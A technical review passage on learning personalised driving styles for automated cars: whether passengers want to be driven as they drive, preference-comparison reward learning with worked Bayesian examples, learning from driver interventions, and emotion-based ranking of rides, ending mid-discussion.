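Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, studied the question on a motorway near Stuttgart, analysing data from 42 Mercedes-Benz employees who did not work on driver assistance. The employees drove the first half of the route as usual and the second half as they would want an automated car to drive. They then rode the same route in the passenger seat of an automated car that drove defensively, and rated its comfort and safety.

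Defensive and moderate drivers, whose own style was similar to the car's, found it significantly more comfortable than more aggressive drivers did. Both groups thought it equally safe. This suggests that similarity affects comfort even when it doesn't affect how safe people feel. But participants experienced only one automated style, so the aggressive drivers might still have preferred the defensive car to one that drove like them.

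Asking people to demonstrate their desired driving style is a good way to separate it from their everyday style, though Basu and colleagues doubt that people can always demonstrate what they want. In Vasile's study, participants also always demonstrated the desired style second, on a different stretch of road, so differences caused by traffic or practice could be mistaken for differences in preference.

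Preferences also differ by age. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hartwich and colleagues (2018) in which drivers aged 25 to 35 favoured a replay of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster driving of the younger group. The older drivers wanted the car to drive faster than they did, the reverse of Basu's finding. They may drive slowly to allow for their slower reactions, which they don't need to do as passengers in an automated car.

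### Whether method explains the split

Reviewers of this literature disagree on whether it shows that people like to be driven the way they drive. *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, a study of speed preferences, describes earlier work as converging on the view that imitating drivers improves their experience. Haselberger and colleagues treat the same idea as a widespread presumption and did not find support for it.

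| Study | Setting | How the researchers determined own style | What riders favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Simulator without motion | One recorded drive | More defensive than own |
| Käthner and Griesche | Simulator with motion | Typical manoeuvre out of 25 | Own or similar, except for the most aggressive drivers |
| Ma and Zhang | Desktop simulator | Questionnaire | A matching car, clearly so only for defensive drivers |
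| Yusof and colleagues | Real road, human driver in the system's role | Assertive or defensive group | Defensive |
| Haselberger and colleagues | Simulator with motion | Imitation of own driving | More passive |
| Florida Atlantic University | Survey | Respondents' own account | Less aggressive than own, unless they trusted the technology |

The studies probably disagree partly because they recorded people's own driving differently. Basu's participants performed each task once, so the replay included any mistakes they made. Käthner and Griesche chose a typical manoeuvre from 25, so drivers had practised and the occasional clumsy attempt was left out. The use of questionnaires does not explain the disagreement, and neither does motion, since results from the two moving simulators differed.

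Recording only one drive per person also makes extreme drivers seem to want a more average car, even if everyone likes their own usual style. Someone whose recorded drive was brisker than usual for them will tend to prefer a calmer one, and someone who drove more slowly than usual will tend to prefer a faster one.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passengers want a lane change to last halfway between their own usual duration and six seconds. Drivers who take four seconds would want five, those who take six would be happy with their own style, and those who take eight would want seven. A study of brisk drivers would then find that people want a calmer car, while a study of gentle drivers would find that people like their own driving.

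This rule would fit the exceptions among the DLR drivers, the older drivers in Hartwich's experiment, and the aggressive drivers in Ma and Zhang's, who may have wanted a driving style between those of the two cars they were offered. But none of these studies tested it, and it would not explain why the preference in Basu's experiment changed from task to task.

If the rule is roughly right, a person's own driving is useful evidence of how they want to be driven, but a poor target to copy. A system could start from the demonstrated style and then shift it, as the prediction rule at DLR did. The size of the shift would have to come from passengers' judgments.

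### Riders' judgments of recorded and learned driving

Peng, Merat and colleagues compared human driving with a learned controller. Their 24 participants rode in a motion simulator along five miles of simulated English road with bends and villages. Two of the three rides were recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The researchers recorded eight people and chose the driver closest to the middle of each group. For the third ride, a neural network trained on ten people's driving supplied the speed and turning commands.

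At 24 points along the road, a beep prompted participants to rate the ride from −5 to +5. On one day they rated comfort, meaning the absence of any uneasiness. On another they rated naturalness, which the researchers defined as closeness to the participant's own driving, so it in effect measures how similar the ride seemed to their own style. The table shows how much higher the odds of a better rating were for the first ride in each pair.

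| Comparison | Comfort | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive human over learned controller | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Defensive human over aggressive human | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Aggressive human over learned controller | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Participants rated the defensive recording higher than the aggressive one for both comfort and naturalness, but the gap was much smaller for naturalness. Those who scored high on a test of sensation seeking, the appetite for risk and novelty, rated the two recordings about equally natural. However, their odds of giving a better comfort rating were 4.5 times as high for the defensive recording. They apparently recognised something of themselves in the aggressive driver but still did not enjoy being the passenger. This goes against Basu's finding that people prefer the style they think is their own.

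Peng and colleagues infer that personality has an influence here, because participants with low scores did find the defensive ride significantly more natural. The evidence is too weak for a firm conclusion, since the groups had only 13 and 11 people and the difference between their estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

The learned controller's poor results are weak evidence about learned driving in general, because it was trained on data from few people, imitated driving directly instead of learning a reward, and relied on simple hand-calibrated controllers to turn its output into motion. Its disadvantage was especially large in some bends, where a controller that holds its speed badly will be rated less comfortable than a competent human driver whatever its style. On rural roads, the odds of a better comfort rating were more than 16 times as high for the defensive recording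 in bends with a radius between 150 and 300 metres, compared with about five times on straight sections. In village bends with a radius between 200 and 300 metres, they were 36 times as high.

Passengers' judgments are missing from much of the work on learned planners. In *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, Menner, Berntorp and Di Cairano (2019) used simulations with four drivers at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories and concluded that their method enables more natural and personalised automated driving. In 2020, Menner and colleagues extended the method and tried it with five drivers. Each drove on a simulated oval track for half an hour at a nominal 50 km/h, half of that time among slower cars. The method estimated how strictly each driver kept to the lane centre, the nominal speed, a comfortable acceleration and a safe distance.

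The resulting planners were clearly different. One took the bends at 25 km/h, like the cautious driver it had learned from. Another, based on a driver with professional test-driving training, took them at 49 km/h. The planners were designed not to copy some habits, such as exceeding the nominal speed and drifting from the lane centre.

The evidence for "natural and personalised" driving is that each planner's speeds, accelerations and distances are similar to the driver's. This does not show whether the test driver would enjoy being driven that way as a passenger. Taking a bend with a radius of about 54 metres at 49 km/h produces a sideways acceleration of roughly 3.5 m/s². That is nearly twice the level that de Winkel's participants called "very bad", although they were rating short pulses they could not see coming.

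### How researchers measure felt comfort

Researchers have no agreed definition of comfort in a car. Beggiato and colleagues describe it as a feeling of well-being, and count familiar manoeuvres, a sense of control and perceived safety among the aspects that matter in automated driving. Vasile and colleagues note that some researchers put comfort and discomfort at opposite ends of one scale, while others think a person can feel both at once. For example, a smooth ride might relax a passenger who is also uneasy about the lorry in front, and a single comfort score would not show both feelings.

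The most common instrument is a questionnaire after the ride. Haselberger and colleagues used five items from a longer ride comfort scale, covering naturalness, workload, predictability, overall comfort and general driving style, along with questions about trust. Such a questionnaire covers several aspects of a ride but cannot show which moment caused a bad rating.

Ratings during the ride can reveal differences that a single rating at the end misses. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, participants' overall comfort ratings at the end showed no significant difference between the aggressive recording and the learned controller (p = .49), but the 24 ratings along the way showed a small, significant one (p = .04). A drawback is that the prompts keep reminding passengers to pay attention to the driving. Some researchers instead give participants a hand controller to express discomfort continuously,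 and Ma and Zhang describe an experiment in which people pressed the accelerator or brake pedal to show more or less trust in the car.

Asking passengers to choose between rides, as DLR did, avoids the problem that one person's rating of 5 may mean the same as another's 7. But choices only rank the rides, so picking the best of three unpleasant rides looks the same as picking the best of three excellent ones. Physiological signals such as heart rate and skin conductance can be measured without asking the passenger anything, but they do not show what the passenger is reacting to.

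People can find a driving style comfortable and still prefer another. The eight aggressive drivers in Ma and Zhang's defensive car rated it fairly comfortable, at 5.75 out of 8, but took over control an average of 2.75 times each, or 22 times in total. Two of them made 12 of these takeovers on straight, open road, where some drivers intervened to speed up. These drivers may have been comfortable but bored. A reward fitted only to comfort ratings would not account for that, and would keep making the car slower.

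### What a convincing test would need

A strong test would record each person several times in every situation, preferably on the road, so that one bad lane change is not mistaken for their style. Weeks later, the person would ride as a passenger in a vehicle or a moving simulator. In the motorway example, they would experience the same lane change as produced by the reward learned from their driving, by a good default, and in a few closely spaced styles on either side of their own. The close spacing would make it possible to measure how far the style they prefer is from the one they demonstrated, which Basu's four rides could not do.

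Neither the passenger nor the person asking the questions should know which driving style each ride uses. People like driving they believe is their own, or believe driving they like is their own, so recognizing their style would distort their ratings. Researchers can check for recognition by asking participants at the end which ride they thought was theirs and comparing the answers with chance. The order of the rides also has to be random, because participants in Vasile's study trusted automated driving more after a single ride, which could favor whichever style comes last.

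The default style used for comparison deserves as much care as the personal reward, because beating a jerky or timid controller shows only that the controller was bad. A fair default would be the style that a separate group of passengers liked best on average, since a manufacturer could sell that car without learning anything about its owner. On the free road at DLR, the adapted style scored only 0.07 points higher than such a default. Without that comparison, researchers could have mistaken the popularity of a generally good style for a benefit of personalisation.

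The test would also need more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a study in which everyone tries every style needs about 34 participants. If each person tries only one style, the study needs about 64 per group. Ma and Zhang's experiment, which used this design, had eight per group. The analysis should treat each person, not each ride, as the independent unit.

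Finally, the car should drive on roads where the person gave no demonstrations, because a replay can show whether people like their own driving but not whether the weights learned from it produce a ride they like elsewhere. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Shah, Weber and Luedtke, starts from the settings people choose for an automated car instead of from their driving. Earlier work indicates that people who can adjust the car's style through a good interface settle on stable preferences, but it remains unclear whether their chosen settings match the way they drive.

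## Learning from comparisons between trajectories

Passengers who have never learned to drive cannot demonstrate a lane change, but they can say which of two lane changes they preferred. *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues) gives two reasons for learning from such comparisons: people find some movements hard to demonstrate, including aggressive driving manoeuvres, and they struggle to put a number on how good a movement is. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) therefore asks whether one manoeuvre is more or less safe than another, rather than for a safety score from 1 to 10. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) adds that people may not know what they want until they see it. Comparisons also don't assume that people want to be driven the way they drive.

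The drawback of comparisons is that a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Telling 1,000 possible sets of weights apart therefore takes at least ten answers, and more if people make mistakes.

### From an answer to the weights

The usual model of an answer is the exponential rule of maximum entropy IRL, applied to a list of two candidates. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rewards of the two trajectories under the weights $w$, the person chooses A with probability

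$$P(A \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta R_A}}{e^{\beta R_A} + e^{\beta R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}},$$

where $\beta$ describes how consistent the person is. With $\beta = 1$, a person chooses a trajectory that is one point better 73% of the time, and one that is three points better 95% of the time. Unlike a driver in recorded traffic, the person has seen both candidates, so researchers don't have to guess which alternatives they considered.

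Before the first question, the program gives every possible set of weights a probability. After each answer, it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid w)\,P(w).$$

Suppose the passenger in the motorway example is equally likely to be a calm rider or a brisk one. Both have a weight of 1 on squared jerk. The calm rider has a weight of 0.945 on time, and their ideal lane change takes six seconds. The brisk rider has a weight of 10.8 on time, and theirs takes four. The program prompts the passenger to choose which of these two lane changes they prefer, with $\beta = 0.2$.

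| | Calm rider | Brisk rider |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the 4-second change | 12.4 | 51.8 |
| Cost of the 6-second change | 6.8 | 65.9 |
| Advantage of 6 seconds, times 0.2 | 1.12 | −2.82 |
| Probability of answering "6" | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Probability of being this rider after the answer "6" | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Probability of being this rider after the answer "4" | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The answer "6" raises the probability that the passenger is the calm rider from 0.5 to $0.75/(0.75+0.06) = 0.93$. The answer "4" is less conclusive, because the calm rider would also give it a quarter of the time. If the passenger answers "6" and then "4" to the same question, the probability falls to 0.78.

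Bayes' rule can only compare the weights on the list. A passenger who wants a five-second change would answer "6" about 59% of the time. Because "6" is stronger evidence for the calm rider than "4" is against, the program would assign a higher and higher probability to this passenger being the calm rider. Practical programs reduce this risk by using a large sample of possible weights, but they still cannot learn about a feature the designers left out.

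### Choosing the next question

In an earlier example, an impatient driver and a nervous driver made the same four-second lane change near the lorry, so their driving could not show which was which. Asking them to compare lane changes near the lorry would not help either, since both would give the same answers. But on an empty road, the nervous driver shares the preferences of the calm rider in the table, and the impatient driver shares those of the brisk rider. A single question about the empty road would therefore help considerably to tell them apart.

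Sadigh and colleagues automate this choice with a method called volume removal. An answer multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would give it. The total probability lost in this step, before the program rescales everything to add up to 1, is the volume removed. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the program's predicted probabilities for the two answers, the expected volume removed is

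$$V = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) = 1 - p_A^2 - p_B^2.$$

The program searches for the pair of trajectories that maximizes $V$. Sadigh and colleagues report that, in simulated driving, their method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them.

$V$ is largest when both answers are equally likely. This can happen because the passenger's preferences are still unknown or because the passenger has no preference between the two trajectories. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with two identical trajectories always maximizes $V$, although the answer provides no information. They suggest that volume removal works in practice only because the search is imperfect. The search tends to stop at a question that scores higher than similar questions, which can be more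 useful than one with two identical trajectories.

Their alternative is to maximise information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. It equals

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits, which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the program. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if the program knew the person's weights, and it is large when the person finds the choice difficult. The next table applies both measures to the calm and brisk riders.

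| Question | Calm rider picks the longer | Brisk rider picks the longer | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 6 seconds | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.482 | 0.415 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 seconds | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.498 | 0.007 |
| 5 or 5 seconds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |

Information gain ranks the three questions correctly, while volume removal reverses their order. Bıyık and colleagues show that the two methods take about the same amount of computation.

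Information gain can also determine when to stop asking questions. Designers can set a minimum gain for each question, for example based on how long it takes to answer, and the program stops when no remaining question reaches its minimum. After the answer "6", asking the same question again would yield only 0.10 bits, because the program can already predict the answer fairly well. If the minimum for that question is 0.2 bits, the program does not repeat it.

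Both methods look only one question ahead, because planning the best sequence of questions takes too much computation. The 2019 paper claims that questions chosen this way are nearly as informative as the best sequence. Bıyık and colleagues (2020) state that information gain has no such guarantee, because the value of a later question does not always shrink as answers come in.

Even choosing questions by looking one step ahead can be slow. In one of their experiments with volume removal on a robot arm, participants waited about 45 seconds for each question and complained about the wait. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reduces such waits by generating several questions at once.

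### How people respond to the questions

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in a simple top-down driving simulation. The reward had four features: distance from the lane centre, speed, heading, and the smallest distance to another vehicle. They first used simulated people with 100 randomly drawn sets of weights, and let the program choose from 500,000 possible questions. With information gain, the program approached the true weights faster, and the simulated people made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions.

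Fifteen people then took part in a study using the driving simulation. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier (p < 0.005) and reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. Afterward, each person watched one drive based on each set of learned weights. On average, they said the drive learned with information gain matched their preferences better (p < 0.05).

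This is reasonable evidence that the choice of questions matters. It is weaker evidence that the learned driving was good, because participants compared it only with the other method's result, not with a well-tuned default. The researchers also had participants rank the features in plain language beforehand to keep their answers consistent, and ordinary passengers may be less consistent.

Researchers can also let people answer that two trajectories are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold $\delta$ to the choice model, so that a person picks A with probability $1/(1 + e^{\delta + R_B - R_A})$. The probability of picking B swaps $R_A$ and $R_B$, and the rest is the probability of answering "about equal". With $\delta = 1$ and two equally good trajectories, that is 46%. In the simulations, this option reduced wrong answers and helped volume removal most, because identical trajectories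 no longer scored highest.

### Asking for a reason

Basu, Singhal and Dragan try to get more out of each question by also asking which feature was most responsible for the preference. In their model, people are more likely to name a feature if it has a high weight and differs a lot between the two trajectories:

$$P(\text{feature } k \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w_k\, |f_k(A) - f_k(B)|}.$$

Ten students each answered 20 ordinary comparison questions and 20 in which they were also asked for a reason. The program learned one reward from each set. Participants then saw how a car would drive under each reward in ten new traffic situations, and in 74% of cases they preferred the driving based on the reward learned with reasons. They also gave it higher ratings for whether they would like to ride in the car. The roughly 100 choices came from only ten people, so the percentage is less certain than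 it would be with that many independent choices.

The reasons may not account for the whole improvement. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with reasons. Under their model, people choose a trajectory that is one point better 83% of the time at the first value and more than 99% of the time at the second. They think $\beta$ was higher partly because their program chose pairs that differed in only a few features, to make the reasons easier to give. A program could choose such pairs without asking for reasons.

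The model also assumes that, for a person with given weights, the choice and the reason are independent. This can make the program overconfident. In the lane change example, with jerk and time as the only features, the six-second change is better only because it is smoother, so a passenger who chooses it and adds "because it is smoother" has not revealed anything new. But the model treats the reason as independent evidence and raises the probability of the calm rider from 0.93 to 0.99. Basu and colleagues mention that the model could instead make the reason depend on the choice.

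Participants also said that giving reasons made the car's workings clearer. Basu's dissertation, which includes this line of work, reports that richer questions increased people's trust in the system. It also extends the questions to preferences that change with the surroundings, such as a passenger wanting a different style in heavy traffic.

### Why demonstrations come first

A few minutes of demonstrated driving give a rough idea of all the reward weights at once, and comparison questions can then clarify what remains uncertain. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues combine the two by using demonstrations to set starting probabilities for the weights, then updating those probabilities with each answer.

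Suppose a person can change lanes in four, five or six seconds and demonstrates the four-second change, with $\beta = 0.2$ as before. The brisk rider would choose four seconds with probability 0.70 and the calm rider with probability 0.15, so the demonstration lowers the probability that the person is calm from 0.5 to 0.18. If the person then prefers the six-second change as a passenger, that probability rises to 0.74. The one comparison outweighs the one demonstration, which is useful if people want a calmer ride than their own driving gives them. After three such demonstrations, the same answer would raise the probability only to 0.12, and the program would still treat the person as brisk.

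Bıyık and colleagues allow for this by giving demonstrations less influence. In most of their experiments, $\beta$ was 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. Their formula for the starting probabilities also leaves out the normalising constant $Z$ of maximum entropy IRL, which depends on the weights. The formula therefore favours weights that give the demonstration a high reward, even if they reward its alternatives equally.

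Collecting demonstrations before asking questions provably yields at least as much information as any other order. The program does not choose the demonstrations, so they are equally informative whenever they arrive, but it can choose better questions if it already has information about the person. In simulations with 100 random sets of weights, one demonstration and up to 15 questions, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

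Having at least one demonstration mattered more than the order. In the driving simulation, a program given one demonstration learned as much from 10 questions as a program given none did from 30. Three demonstrations were better than one only during the first 10 questions. In a simulated robot-arm task, three were worse than one. The researchers attribute this to poorer demonstrations that pulled the starting probabilities away from the true weights.

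The driving result is probably optimistic, because the researchers produced the demonstrations by computing the best trajectory for the same weights that the program was trying to learn. Demonstrations from someone who drives briskly but wants a calm ride would give the program a worse start, and it might need more questions to recover than the demonstrations saved.

The test of the combined method with real people used a robot arm instead of a car. Fifteen people taught the arm to reach a goal, either with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 questions. They thought the arm performed better with the combined method and preferred to use that method again (p < 0.05 for both), though they did not find it easier. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, which put the demonstration-only method at a disadvantage. Most drivers control a car much better than these people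 controlled the arm, so the advantage of adding questions could be smaller for driving.

### Tuning a planner from a passenger's answers

The methods above assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Preferential Bayesian optimisation makes a weaker assumption. It treats the planner's weights as dials and learns how much the passenger likes each setting, whatever the reason. It does so with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a smooth function from scattered data and gives the uncertainty of the estimate at every point. If $G(\theta)$ is the passenger's liking for the setting $\theta$, the program offers the two settings that maximise

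$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{G(\theta_a),\, G(\theta_b)\}\big].$$

This favours pairs in which at least one setting could be very good. The aim is to find a setting the passenger likes, so the program does not use questions to learn exactly how much they dislike bad ones.

In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) worked with Volkswagen to apply the method to a planner. They found that tuning more than three weights took an impractical number of drives, and that many of the settings the method tried would have been unpleasant for a passenger. To reduce both problems, they recorded several people driving the same route and built a "virtual decision-maker" that prefers settings whose trajectories resemble those recordings. Its answers give the program a starting point before the passenger answers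 anything. The program treats them as much less reliable than the passenger's own answers, so the passenger can overrule them. In simulation, this found good settings faster and tried fewer bad ones.

In March 2026, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, extended the approach to five weights: for speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration, and forward and sideways jerk. Instead of turning the recordings into artificial comparisons, they use them to give each setting a numerical score. Their more successful model is

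$$G_{\text{passenger}}(\theta) = G_{\text{recordings}}(\theta) + \delta(\theta),$$

where $\delta$ is a correction that the program learns from the passenger's answers. If the passenger likes what the recorded drivers do, the correction stays small and the program needs few answers.

The program evaluated 100 settings in simulation, which needs no passenger, before collecting any comparisons. Across five trials, a standard version that used comparisons alone needed about 10 to 15 of them to reach the performance that the new models had before their first comparison. Each comparison takes two drives, so the new models save about 20 to 30 drives, or 100 to 150 minutes if each drive lasts five minutes.

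The experiment used a simulated passenger that always preferred the trajectory closer to a model fitted to one driver's recordings. The researchers explain that they needed known preferences to measure how far each recommendation was from the best one. But this passenger never makes a mistake, and its preferences match one person's driving by design. Both properties help a method that starts from recorded driving. For a real passenger who wants a calmer ride than any of the recorded drivers gave, the starting point would be worse and the saving smaller.

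### Watching and riding

People who compare clips on a screen cannot feel the car move. They can see that one of the two lane changes is quicker and leaves a larger gap to the lorry, but not that it pushes passengers sideways more than twice as hard.

More questions would not correct this error. Suppose the calm rider watches the two lane changes on a screen that conveys only a quarter of the discomfort from jerk. The two clips seem almost equally good to her, so she chooses each about half the time. A program built on the assumption that she feels the full jerk would estimate that she wants a lane change of about 4.8 seconds, when she would want six seconds in a moving car. Further answers would narrow the estimate around the wrong duration.

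The existing driving studies avoid the problem partly because of the features they use. The four features in the simulation by Bıyık and colleagues and the seven used by Basu, Singhal and Dragan all concern the car's position, direction and speed. The seven include distance to other cars and a preference for the right-hand lane. People can judge most of the features in both sets by eye, but neither set includes acceleration or jerk. Theiner and colleagues tune the weights on those two, but without a real passenger. None of these experiments tested whether a real person's comparisons can teach a car how hard to brake or how quickly to move sideways.

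The most direct solution is to ask people while they ride. Theiner and colleagues designed their 2025 method to use a passenger's feedback while the car drives, and to start from a point that spares the passenger the worst settings. It is still unclear whether this works with real passengers, but people can compare rides they have felt, as the drivers at DLR did in a moving simulator.

When passengers compare real rides, they have to remember the first while they judge the second, and traffic may differ between the two. Motion sickness from the first ride can also make the second feel worse, so the order should be random and the rides short. Since every comparison takes two drives, it would make sense to ask about distance and lane position on a screen and save the rides for questions about braking, acceleration and jerk.

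## Learning from takeovers and passengers' reactions

Learning from interventions requires no extra drives, unlike learning from comparisons between real rides. Neither method relies on the assumption that people want to be driven the way they drive. But an intervention shows only that the driver disliked what the car was doing or about to do, not exactly what they wanted instead.

Suppose the driver in the motorway example never wants to be less than 60 metres from the lorry, a headway of two seconds. The gap is shrinking by five metres every second, so if she takes two seconds to notice and move her foot, she starts braking at 50 metres. She may then brake so hard that the gap grows to 80. A program would learn a gap of 50 metres if it copied the gap at which she started braking, or 80 if it copied the gap she ended up with.

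### Why drivers intervene

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked drivers why they intervened. Their 17 participants, all recruited within Porsche, commuted for a week with an assistance function that controls speed but not steering. It keeps to the speed limit, slows for bends and roundabouts, and follows the vehicle ahead. After each intervention, the driver recorded a voice note about what they had done, why, and what they would have preferred. Over 4,334 kilometres they intervened 3,335 times, about once every 1.7 minutes.

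With every driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions reflected a personal preference, 27.7% dealt with traffic that the function does not handle, such as red lights, 12.3% corrected wrong sensor or map data, and 2.3% were accidental. A program that treated every intervention as a personal preference would therefore misclassify almost half of them.

The preferences were mostly about speed. Drivers adjusted the speed on a straight road in a quarter of all interventions, and in nearly two-thirds of those cases they raised the set speed, usually to slightly above the legal limit. Only 1.1% of all interventions changed how the car followed another vehicle, although the researchers did not analyse changes to the following-distance setting. A car can therefore learn a lot about preferred speed from data like these, but little about how close to get to a lorry.

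Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied with the function (a correlation of −0.60). The correlation was significant for interventions in situations the function should handle (−0.53) but not for those in other situations (−0.32). With only 17 drivers, the difference between these two correlations could be due to chance. The correlations also don't show whether a car that learned from the interventions would make its driver more satisfied.

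### From a correction to a new speed profile

In February 2026, Schwager and colleagues published an algorithm that learns from such interventions, along with a test of it. The algorithm stores a planned speed for every point on a route. After each drive, it changes the plan wherever the driver used a pedal:

1. It stretches the intervention backwards to make up for the driver's delay. If the intervention ended at distance $d_n$ along the road, each earlier point $d_i$ moves to $d_i' = d_i - 0.5\,(d_n - d_i)$. The starting point moves back by at most three seconds of driving, and by less around sharp bends.
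2. It adjusts the stretched speeds so that they join the speed the car was driving before, without a jump.
3. It averages the result with the car's own plan, to allow for overcorrection.
4. It smooths the average.

Suppose the car slows from 22 to 20 metres per second for a gentle bend. The driver finds this too slow, presses the accelerator at 400 metres and releases it at 500, when the car has reached 26 metres per second. Stretching moves the start of the intervention back to 350 metres. The table gives the speeds in metres per second before smoothing.

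| Position | Car's plan | Speed driven | After stretching and joining | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 m | 22 | 22 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 400 m | 20 | 20 | 23.3 | 21.7 |
| 450 m | 20 | 23 | 24.7 | 22.3 |
| 500 m | 20 | 26 | 26.0 | 23.0 |

The new plan has neither the slowdown that annoyed her nor the burst of speed with which she corrected it.

The average of the planned and corrected speeds matches what the driver wants only if she overshoots by as much as the car fell short. If she wants 23 metres per second, a plan of 20 and a correction to 26 average to the right speed. If she corrects to exactly 23, the new plan is 21.5, and she has to intervene again on the next drive. The algorithm relies on this repetition, since each new plan becomes the starting point for the next correction. It copies changes to the set speed without averaging.

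### Learning a place instead of a reward

The algorithm learns how fast each driver wants to go at each point on a road, without using features or weights. Schwager and colleagues chose this approach because further analysis of the commuter data showed that drivers intervened consistently in a few bends but not in similar ones. A reward that penalised sideways acceleration less would speed the car up in all these bends, including those where the driver was already content.

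Learning by location can also capture things that no feature describes, such as a hedge that blocks the view into one bend. And a mistake affects only the place where it happened.

The disadvantage is that nothing carries over to a new road. A driver who has spent weeks correcting the car on her way to work would have to start again on holiday, whereas even a rough estimate of her reward weights would apply there. The car also stores the speed she wanted without the reason for it, so it cannot adapt when it rains or when she is in a hurry.

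Drivers also intervene because of traffic. If a driver accelerates because the car is slowing down behind a lorry, a system that stored this correction would speed up at the same spot the next day, when the lorry is gone. Schwager and colleagues therefore limit learning to free driving. On a real road, the software would have to sort interventions by their cause. The researchers cite a neural network that can separate voluntary interventions from those that traffic makes necessary, and suggest learning only from corrections that a driver repeats over several trips.

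### What drivers thought of the adaptive car

Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tested the algorithm in a moving simulator, on a winding 4.5-kilometre country road. After two practice drives, they drove the road three times with the ordinary function. They could intervene on the first two drives but not the third, and then they filled in questionnaires. They repeated this with the adaptive function, which had already learned from their second drive with the ordinary one.

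| | Ordinary function | Adaptive function |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time under any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share under a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share under a set-speed intervention | 39.8% | 12.4% |

All these differences are statistically significant. Forty of the 43 drivers preferred the adaptive function's speed profile.

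The drop in intervention time is partly due to how the researchers measured it. With the ordinary function, drivers had to re-enter any change to the set speed on every drive, and the researchers counted all the time a change was active. With the adaptive function, which remembers such changes, they counted only new ones. A driver who always wanted five kilometres per hour more would therefore seem to stop intervening, although the car was going at the same speed as before. The pedal figures, which are a fairer comparison, show a reduction of almost half.

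All participants tried the ordinary function first, because the adaptive one needed data from those drives. They had driven the road five times when they rated the ordinary function and eight times when they rated the adaptive one, so familiarity may have raised the second rating. They also knew that the functions would adjust to their preferences in some way, so they may have expected an improvement. Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain why 40 of 43 people preferred the second speed profile, but it could account for part of the gain.

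The study also doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation. The ordinary function never exceeded the speed limit, but many commuters in the earlier study wanted to drive slightly above it. A single profile averaged over other drivers' corrections might also have pleased most participants.

The adaptive function learned from every input, including accidental ones, and the affected drivers found it difficult and irritating to undo what it had learned. The most common complaint was that the function's behavior was not explained. For example, the display might show a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier correction. Six participants rated the adaptive function lower overall than the ordinary one, and several said this was mainly because of the lack of information, even though they preferred the adaptive function's speed profile. A reward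 for speed and smoothness would not capture this complaint.

### Ranking rides by a passenger's emotions

In a fully automated car, nobody may be able to take over, so some researchers want to learn from passengers' reactions instead. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, published in October 2026, describes a complete system of this kind for a simulated three-lane motorway. It assumes that the car can measure a passenger's emotion at every moment. After two one-minute rides, the program treats the ride with the higher average emotion score as preferred, so the passenger doesn't have to remember or compare them. It then updates the weights with the same choice model used for answers to preference queries.

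To account for the passenger, the planner penalizes slowness, acceleration and motion sickness. Because sickness builds up, the planner tracks its current level on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting) and predicts how each plan would change it over the next ten seconds. The weight on collision risk stays fixed, so the passenger's emotions cannot lower it.

The passengers are formulas. The emotion score of "Bob", for example, is

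$$e = v - 2\,|a_{\text{lon}}| - 3\,|a_{\text{lat}}| - 4M,$$

where $M$ is his sickness level. It might seem that the program should learn the ratios 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the planner's costs have different shapes. For Bob, one extra metre per second is always worth one point. The planner's cost of slowness is the squared shortfall from 25 metres per second, so the same extra speed matters about twice as much at 15 metres per second as at 20. No single weight can match Bob's formula at both speeds.

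The weight on sickness differs even more. The researchers gave Bob three levels of susceptibility but kept the coefficient at 4 for all three.

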